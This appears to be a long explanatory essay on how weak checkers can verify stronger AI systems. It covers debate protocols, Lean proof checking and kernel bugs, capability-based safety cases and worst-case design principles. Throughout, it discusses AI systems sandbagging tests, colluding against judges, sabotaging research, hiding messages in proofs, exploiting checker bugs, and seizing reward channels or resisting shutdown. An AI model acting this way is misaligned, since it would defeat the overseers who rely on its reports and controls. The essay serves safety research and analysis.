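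Sum-check applies to logical problems because logical formulas can be written as polynomials. In the 3-SAT problem, replacing "and" with multiplication and "not x" with 1 − x turns a list of conditions into a polynomial that equals 1 for every assignment that satisfies the list and 0 for all others. Summing the polynomial over all assignments therefore counts the satisfying ones. This lets a prover convince the checker that a list has no satisfying assignments, even though nobody knows how to write a short conventional proof for every such list.

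This argument assumes no limit on a dishonest prover's ability, but an honest prover may need exponential time to compute the formulas. That matters for AI because a check is useless if no honest system can pass it.

### Proofs that need a bounded prover

Many short proofs in practical use are sound only against provers with limited computing power, and cryptographers call such proofs arguments. A common way to make one, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986, is to replace the checker's coin flips with a hash of the prover's messages. The prover can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

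But this also lets the prover see the coins before settling on an answer. Suppose the checker in Freivalds' test computed its forty columns from a hash of C. A dishonest prover could try one wrong C after another until one passed. If each has a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing, the prover needs about 2⁴⁰ attempts, which take about 18 minutes at a billion a second. Designers respond by making the chance much smaller, perhaps 2⁻¹²⁸, so the guarantee again depends on an absolute bound on the prover's computation. It also depends on the hash function having no weakness that a better codebreaker could find. An AI system that found such a weakness could get false claims accepted, but the weakness would not help it against a checker that tossed real coins.

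### Debate, and the honest debater's workload

Few questions people ask AI systems reduce to sums of polynomials. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed settling the others by debate between two AI systems. They proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some position in a board game. One debater plays White, the other plays Black, and a judge who knows only the rules looks at the final position.

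*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes one call to a software library, and the dispute narrows to which version of the library is installed. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

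The 2018 theorem allows a dishonest debater of any ability, but it requires the honest debater to be just as able, since perfect play may take exponential time. It also assumes that the judge answers the final small question correctly.

Real debaters have limits, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit them. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor of x. The honest debater has to choose a range that does, then a smaller range within it, and so on, which amounts to factoring x.

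Both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can locate it. The dishonest debater has done almost no work, but to find the flaw, the honest one would need to solve a problem that nobody can solve at that size. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

### Writing the whole argument down

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed one solution, doubly-efficient debate. It applies to questions that a person could settle by following a procedure with polynomially many steps, including steps that call for human judgement. They proved that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest one does exponentially more. The judge has to check only a small part of the argument and is again assumed to get that part right.

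This works because one debater has to write out every step. The other can repeat the procedure and point to the first mistake, which the judge then examines. In the prime-number example, the dishonest debater would have to write out a division for every possible factor, and there are far too many.

This requires the debaters to write a lot. If a full argument has a million steps, a debate that keeps halving the disputed part reaches a single step in 20 rounds, but in a doubly-efficient debate the debaters must write out all million steps. In the programming example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

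### Putting probabilities on claims

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the narrowing but changes what the second debater has to do. The prover, Alice, answers a question, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice divides the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
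3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.

The next round takes up that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice gains if she correctly names the direction of an error in Bob's probabilities and loses if she names the wrong direction. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Alice has to show that Bob's estimates are wrong, and she can't, so Bob doesn't have to find the false subclaim.

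Under the general theorem, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument meets a condition called stability, is guaranteed a minimum average score against any Bob, however powerful. For any Alice, honest or dishonest, some Bob can limit her average score to roughly that minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. A developer can therefore tell from Alice's score whether training has made her accurate.

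The suitable Bob may consult Alice's strategy many times, and he needs somewhat more computation than she does. Developers are well placed to meet this relative bound because Alice and Bob can be copies of the same model. Bob then improves when Alice does, and the developer can give him extra computing time. The proof assumes that each copy pursues its own score, so it guarantees nothing if the two cooperate against the judge.

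The debate theorem also gives a weaker kind of guarantee than Freivalds'. His checker is a fixed procedure that anyone can run, whereas the theorem only establishes that a suitable Bob exists, and training still has to find him.

### What stability costs

Stability limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can add up. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion changes is at most ρ times the largest chance that any one subclaim changes. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 50 of those 200, a quarter, are wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If those ten are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 35 per cent.

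Bob can defeat a correct but delicate argument by doubting every part of it a little. The protocol then rejects the argument, which is safe but makes the protocol less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious anyway of conclusions that depend very precisely on many uncertain judgements. That is reasonable for medical evidence, but a single wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof or break a computer program, and proofs and programs are what people most want machines to check.

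Stability also affects the amount of computation. If the debate has d levels below the original question, the honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 2 and ten levels, that is about 1/2,000, and with ρ = 4 it is about one in four million. Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough for such small scores to mean something. In the proof, the size of his strategy grows with

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

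where q is the number of subclaims at each level, n is the length of the question and η is the extra score that Bob's remaining errors may give Alice. The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims and about ten billion for ten. To guarantee more than 95 per cent correct answers with ρ = 2 and ten levels, η has to be about one in 200,000, so 1/η² contributes another factor of 42 billion. These are upper limits for the worst case, and a trained estimator may need far less. But like the polynomial-time guarantees of cryptography, the theorem gives little reassurance about any debate of practical size.

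An earlier version of the paper defined stability slightly differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

### The judge in the theorem and the judge in the room

All three debate theorems treat human judgement as a fixed source of correct answers to small questions. Real judges make mistakes. If they share a blind spot, as panels of AI checkers do, a dishonest debater can design an argument whose one false step falls in that blind spot.

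Suppose an argument has a million small steps and people consistently misjudge one in a thousand. They would rarely misjudge a step chosen at random, but a dishonest debater has about a thousand places to hide a lie. Debate makes each question easier, which should reduce the number of misjudged steps. It can't reduce the number to zero, and a more able debater will be better at finding those that remain. Because the judge has these weaknesses, safety still depends on the prover's ability.

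In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched how debate could support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. They propose to train the agent through debate and to keep training it while it works. The argument depends on four claims:

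- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while in use.
- The work can tolerate some errors.

The debate theorems mainly address the second claim. A developer has to establish the others by experiment, which is difficult for the first if the agent avoids trying certain strategies during training. The fourth claim is needed because the theorems concern average performance. If 95 per cent of a thousand research results are right, 50 are still wrong. The theorems don't prevent the agent from saving its wrong answers for the cases that matter most.

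### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians already use weak checkers on far more able provers. In the programming language Lean, they can write a claim and its proof exactly enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if a fixed set of logical rules allows it. The kernel doesn't need to make random choices because it reads the entire proof, and its work depends on what the proof contains, however hard the proof was to find.

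In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in the 1990s. Anthropic (2026) reports that the proof is about 13 million lines long, uses three standard axioms and passed two external checkers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had led a project with the same goal since 2024, compiled the code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

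By September, mathematicians were waiting for Lean to check their proofs before announcing results. Computational Complexity (2026) records that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Levent Alpöge on equations for fluid flow, published three results with Lean proofs but held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part one half, apart from those at the negative even numbers. These zeros are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Alpöge published no human-readable version, and he acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to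 Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

The Lean community and the Mathlib community, which maintains Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. One independent checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, when Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* described both proofs.

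Alpöge's proof also covers part of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked five main theorems. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that they include the version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function, but not the conjectures about wider families.

People can therefore know that a claim is true without knowing why. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Infobae reports that Scott Aaronson now presumes any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, because both companies back their claims with Lean certificates.

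### The claim at the top of the file

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the claim in the file, but people have to decide whether it is the claim they care about. A file could assume that some whole number is greater than five and less than three, then conclude that the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The proof is easy and valid, because no such number exists and anything follows from an impossible assumption. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned of proofs that place inconsistent assumptions before the theorem or add their own axioms.

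Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that looks like ordinary algebra may mean something else.

Alpöge's proof was well protected against such mistakes because other people had written the claim before he had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that put the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib. According to the two communities' joint statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they made sure that Alpöge had proved this version by putting the claim in a separate file that imports only Mathlib and using two independent tools to compare it with his theorem. Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined the claim and the definitions behind it. People therefore had to judge only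 a short statement and some well-used definitions, while the computer checked the 17 million lines.

New claims don't have this history. If someone asks an AI system to write both the claim and the proof, the system can prove something easier than they intended. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* therefore writes the main statements with as little AI help as possible.

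### Attacking the checker

Lean's logical rules do not depend on who wrote the proof, but the kernel, the program that applies those rules, may contain bugs, and a more able prover is more likely to find them. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that could make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean (2026) reported that the bug did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs.

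A second bug that month did affect it. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, wrote that the disproof exploited a fault in the kernel and that they released a fix within an hour of receiving a report of the bug on 28 July.

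The usual defence is to run several checkers, written by different people in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This is a good argument about accidental errors, but an attacker can exploit a different bug in each checker. Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, one of the independent checkers, as Lean acknowledged when it released the fix.

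Running more checkers still helps, because the attacker has to find a bug in each and exploit them all in one proof. This protects much better than a panel of AI models can, since a bug in a proof checker disappears once somebody finds and fixes it. But how well it protects depends on how good the attacker is at finding bugs.

Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. So the safety of those two programs' logic again doesn't depend on the prover's ability. A fault in the computer or the compiler could still cause them to accept a false proof.

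The checks found no errors in Alpöge's proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Sutherland's log still listed some repeat checks as unfinished, including another run of the full proof through the standard kernel. But so many separate checks were already complete that getting a false proof past them would have required extraordinary deception.

### Work with no exact claim

Programmers can use Lean to prove facts about software as well as mathematics, so a developer could ask an AI system to prove that its code is safe, but someone would first have to define "safe". For the payment software that accepts a transfer of minus £1,000, a reasonable-looking specification might require that a transfer never changes the total amount of money in all accounts. The faulty program meets this specification because one customer gains exactly what another loses. The AI system could therefore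 give a valid proof that the program meets its specification, even though a customer could still use the program to steal money.

The developer could add the rule that every transfer must be positive. Each such rule holds against a prover of any ability, but developers can add only the rules they think of. For requests such as "give me sound advice" or "do nothing I would object to", nobody knows how to write the rules.

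Checking an answer also doesn't limit what else the system does. A Lean file can run other code while it compiles, so a file with a valid proof could also contain an attack on the machine. The reviewers of Alpöge's proof avoided this by running the checkers on an exported copy that could not execute anything.

Even an answer that can't execute anything can carry a message. A system that can choose among 1,024 equally valid proofs can convey ten bits by its choice, and a 17-million-line proof leaves room for far more. The kernel would accept every version, because it checks only whether the theorem follows.

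## How long do developers' measured capability limits hold?

Most work that people want from AI systems doesn't involve an exact claim that could be proved in Lean. Developers therefore also test what a new model can do, and release it if it seems too weak to cause a disaster. They are making an inability argument, that the model is safe because it couldn't do the harmful thing even if it tried. This argument relies on an absolute bound, like a cipher designer's limit of 2⁸⁰ operations. But the developer measures the bound on one model at one time, and is usually already training another that may exceed it.

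### From a threat to a test score

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the general form of the argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, applied it to cyberattacks. It has four main steps:

1. **Threat.** The developer names who might do what harm. For example, a person with no technical training might use the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice hacker. The developer starts with the easiest threats, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
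2. **Proxy task.** Testing a real attack would be dangerous, so the developer chooses safe tasks that need the same skills. Goemans and colleagues suggest exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The developer also tests people, to learn what score an apprentice gets.
3. **Result.** Evaluators give the model tools, train it further on examples of the task, and check that it still scores below the apprentice.
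4. **Margin.** The developer sets the limit well below the dangerous score, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

The second step serves the same purpose as a security reduction in cryptography. The developer must show that any model able to carry out the attack would also pass the proxy task, but has to rely on experiments and expert opinion where a cryptographer would have a proof. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model happens to do badly.

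### Does a failed test show inability?

It is much harder to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one, because a single success proves the ability, while a failure can have other causes, including bad luck. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, runs each model six times on every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By the reasoning behind the 3/N rule, six failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 39 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who could try ten times without penalty would have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Results from many similar tasks give a firmer estimate, but they don't rule out success on the particular task an attacker cares about.

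Evaluators may also fail at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found its attack on seven-round AES only after a researcher rejected its first reports of failure. Better instructions, tools or further training can greatly raise a model's score. Goemans and colleagues recommend refining all of these on practice tasks until more work brings little improvement. Even then, a government's hackers might be able to train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators lack.

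A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on human demonstrations of the task, because a model that still fails after this probably can't do it. But this test could still miss an ability if the training uses too few examples or has a technical fault, if the model knows a different method from the one demonstrated, or if a very advanced model resists the training. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't understand well when the method works.

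In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. That assumption is less safe for more capable models, especially if they can recognise tests. A margin can allow for evaluators' mistakes if evaluators can roughly estimate their size, but choosing one is much harder when the model can deliberately lower its score. An inability argument was supposed to hold whatever the model's goals, but it now requires the developer to assume that the model did not deliberately underperform.

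### When to test again

Anthropic's earlier policy had the nearest equivalent to a key-length schedule, calling for new tests whenever effective compute rose fourfold. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted upwards for better training methods. If training computation grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the largest models, a fourfold rise takes about ten months. If better methods also triple the effect of that computation each year, it takes about six months. An early version of OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, which would take about five months without the better methods and three with them.

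A schedule based on compute is easy to follow, but a fourfold rise in compute doesn't correspond to any fixed rise in dangerous ability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies instead on periodic risk reports and a published roadmap for the company's safety work.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. Anthropic has promised that by then it will make its models harder to steal and monitor its internal development closely. In August 2026 it reported that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published the result on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as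 before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That estimate is just below two, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thinks it probably has. Anthropic's August limit may therefore have stopped holding within three months, or it may already have been out of date when the company published it. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's share, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

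METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a schedule based only on raw compute would have missed it. Outsiders who tested only released models could have missed it too, because part of the evidence came from three internal models that were better than any public model.

OpenAI defines levels of dangerous ability in its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the 2025 version, a model rated High in cybersecurity could remove obstacles that now limit large-scale attacks. A model rated Critical could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development.

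OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. About seven months later, in September, it rated another model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical, so the claim that its models were below that level no longer held. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

### Measuring the trend

To predict when the next limit will stop holding, a developer needs a measure of ability that it can track from one model to the next. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known one, METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and records how often each model completes them. It fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes of human work.

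The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and estimated a doubling time of 131 days from 2023 onwards, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. The estimate from 2024 onwards was 89 days. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

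METR soon ran short of difficult tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, its success rate doesn't fall to one half at any task length METR tests, so METR can tell only that the model's horizon is long.

On 20 November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

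The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a similar horizon for cyberattack skills, but at an 80 per cent success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the horizon's doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026. The next two models it reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

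AISI's test also has a ceiling. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and also managed the sixth when AISI removed the limit on how much the model could write.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once its time horizon reaches a certain length, and its current model's horizon is an eighth as long. Three doublings use up this eightfold margin. In general, if the horizon doubles every T months, an m-fold margin lasts T × log₂ m months.

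| Margin | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4.7 months | 4 months | 2.9 months |
| 8 times | 24 months | 14 months | 12 months | 8.8 months |
| 64 times | 48 months | 28 months | 24 months | 18 months |

Based on AISI's estimate at the time, a developer with an eightfold cyber margin in November 2025 would have expected it to last until November 2027. Under the revised estimate three months later, the margin would have been expected to run out ten months earlier, in January 2027.

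Responding takes up part of this time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, which uses little of the margin, but building new safeguards could take much longer. If it takes six months, the developer has to start while the margin is still 2.8 times for a doubling time of four months, or 4.1 times for a doubling time of 89 days.

The table also assumes that the developer knows how large the margin is. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose the dangerous level is 96 hours, eight times the central estimate, and the horizon doubles every four months. The margin then lasts 12 months if the estimate is right, nearly 17 if the true horizon is 5.3 hours, and about two if it is 66 hours.

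Longer tasks would narrow that range, but METR's human timings are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in these timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to nearly five months of progress. Such errors therefore make the size of a margin uncertain but have little effect on estimates of how fast it shrinks.

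Equal multiples of task length are also not always equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed that range long ago, but if difficulty also changes little across some range of longer tasks, a single new model could eliminate a margin that spans it.

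A cipher's user can choose a longer key, but an AI developer can't move the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The developer can only set its capability limit lower and restrict models earlier, which makes them less useful.

### Why task length is not attack cost

Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't remove one bit of security, or any other fixed amount, because the hours in a time horizon measure a different kind of work from the hours needed to break a cipher. An attacker searching for a key can divide the work among a thousand machines and finish a thousand times sooner. METR deliberately excludes such work from its long tasks, and counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault and the next step depends on what the programmer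 has already tried. Extra copies of a model don't shorten such a task in proportion.

A time horizon is measured at a fixed chance of success, usually one half, and depends on a budget the evaluator chose, whereas a concrete security claim starts from the attacker's budget. An attacker can choose a bigger budget than the evaluator did. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without that cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In its larger exercises, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

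The attacker may also accept a success rate much lower than one half. Repeated attempts help only on some tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help mainly with the last group, and a developer can't tell from the horizon alone which group a particular attack belongs to.

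Other differences between tests and real work make models look more capable than they are. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no opponents and rarely penalize mistakes. An attacker on a real network may face human defenders, and one mistake could reveal the attack. AISI's larger exercises also use undefended networks.

Figures from real work support this objection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These rates imply a horizon of only a few hours on OpenAI's own work, although METR's chart had already passed 16 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are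 Wrong* that horizons on real work are also growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

If Naam is right, a developer who relies on the charts may restrict a model earlier than necessary, which is safer than restricting it too late. But performance varies widely between kinds of work, and the averages don't show this. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A low average for research would provide little reassurance if the model were much better at the one skill an attack needed.

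### The case for temporary limits

These doubling times describe successive models. A released model with fixed weights (the numbers set by training) doesn't improve along the same curve. Its limit has to allow for better tools, further training and more persistent users, but not for next year's model, which will get its own tests. An inability argument can therefore justify releasing one model even if it would fail for the model's successor.

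Clymer and colleagues include a time limit in their definition of a safety case. The developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed deployment window is below some threshold, such as 0.1 per cent, and has to test again before extending the window. Other industries work in a similar way. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system.

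A temporary limit is useful only if the developer can act when it expires. Goemans and colleagues want every cyber safety case to come with a procedure for revising it and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm might spread faster than anyone could respond, and that a company has strong financial reasons not to withdraw a product. A company that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them, because anyone may have kept a copy. Such a model needs a margin large enough to cover every later improvement in how people use it.

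The developer also has to start testing before release. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that had undergone further training, and in three of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. The earlier result no longer described what the model could do, even though its name hadn't changed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies' policies typically provide for tests during training and both before and after deployment.

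In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training itself. These would help with models that a company uses internally for months before release, or never releases. But a developer deciding whether to begin training can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so an inability argument at that stage depends on a forecast. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March METR had measured a model at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

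Re-testing also can't support an inability argument once a model has the dangerous ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability as the expected basis for early safety cases, but unlikely to remain the main argument in the long run. Clymer and colleagues rate the usefulness of inability arguments for very capable systems as weak, because a model that could do half of the paid mental work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

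In the next argument on their list, control, the developer accepts that the model could do harm but argues that monitoring and other restrictions would stop it. The developer must still show that the model can't get past those restrictions. Evaluators have to choose tasks that stand in for evading the restrictions, draw out the model's full ability and leave a margin for later improvements, so the developer again depends on a measured limit that a better model may exceed.

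## Should a safe design assume any limit on the system's ability?

Some researchers look for designs that would be safe at any level of ability, so that safety doesn't depend on measured limits. Others accept that the limits are temporary and want to use today's systems, while people can still check them, to help make later ones safe. In 2026 several AI companies began to argue for slowing the growth in AI ability.

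### Suppose the system could do anything

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks developers to imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do harm, he wants them to treat this as a bug, even if they never expect it to have such power. He thinks nobody can be very confident about the upper limit of an advanced system's power, so its safety shouldn't depend on a guess about that limit.

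AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general AI system, fails this test. AIXI chooses the actions that bring it the most reward, which arrives as a number through an input channel. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the number and use it to reward good work. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel and making sure nobody could take it back. A weaker system with the same aim might work well for years, but only because it couldn't seize the channel.

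Yudkowsky suggests two ways to avoid such dependence. The first is to have the system itself detect any new ability and stop until its programmers approve its use. Programmers who instead watch for sudden gains in ability and keep a pause button ready are assuming that no gain will come faster than they can react. The second is to list the kinds of plan a system may carry out, instead of the kinds it may not. When the system becomes able to do something nobody foresaw, a narrow list of permitted plans excludes it automatically, while a list of forbidden plans probably won't cover it.

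A related rule, the non-adversarial principle, is that developers should never design a system to be in conflict with its operators. To keep a system off the internet, they would first try to build one that wouldn't use a connection even if it had one, and then disconnect it anyway. Similarly, a nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, but it is designed to keep the core from melting. Under this principle, a system that searches for a way out is a failure even if it finds none, because its developers are relying on having thought of every route that a system cleverer than they are could find.

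Cryptographers can't follow this principle because they can't control who attacks their ciphers. AI developers build the system that could be an adversary, so they may be able to avoid creating one.

### Looking for the worst case

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, also wants methods that keep working as systems become more capable. ARC's researchers look for them through a kind of game in which one player proposes a way of training a system and another describes how the training could go wrong, assuming the worst about anything unknown. The proposal fails if that story is at all plausible, even if it is unlikely. The players don't have to forecast how capable the system will be or estimate how often a method would fail.

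ARC's 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge" illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system has information that the diamond is gone, but people watching the footage can't tell. The developer wants the system to report such information, and trains it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in cases where people know the answer.

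A system that honestly reports what it knows would pass this training, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the footage would say and gives that answer. The two give the same answers whenever people can check them, and differ only when the system knows something people can't see. ARC considered several remedies, including hiring better-informed people to supply the answers and favouring simpler or faster programs, and found a plausible way for each to fail.

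### No known design passes

Critics can fairly object that nobody has built a useful general system that meets either standard. Even a shutdown button is difficult to reconcile with the non-adversarial principle. A system told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so a thorough search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to prevent a shutdown. The developer has to exclude the dangerous part of the search and keep the useful part, which is an open problem in general.

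Yudkowsky agrees that the problem is unsolved. In *AGI Ruin*, he says it is too difficult for the field as it stands but not impossible in principle, and he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing simple ideas that work. The failure to find such ideas so far is weak evidence that none exist, just as a failed search for an attack is weak evidence that a cipher is secure.

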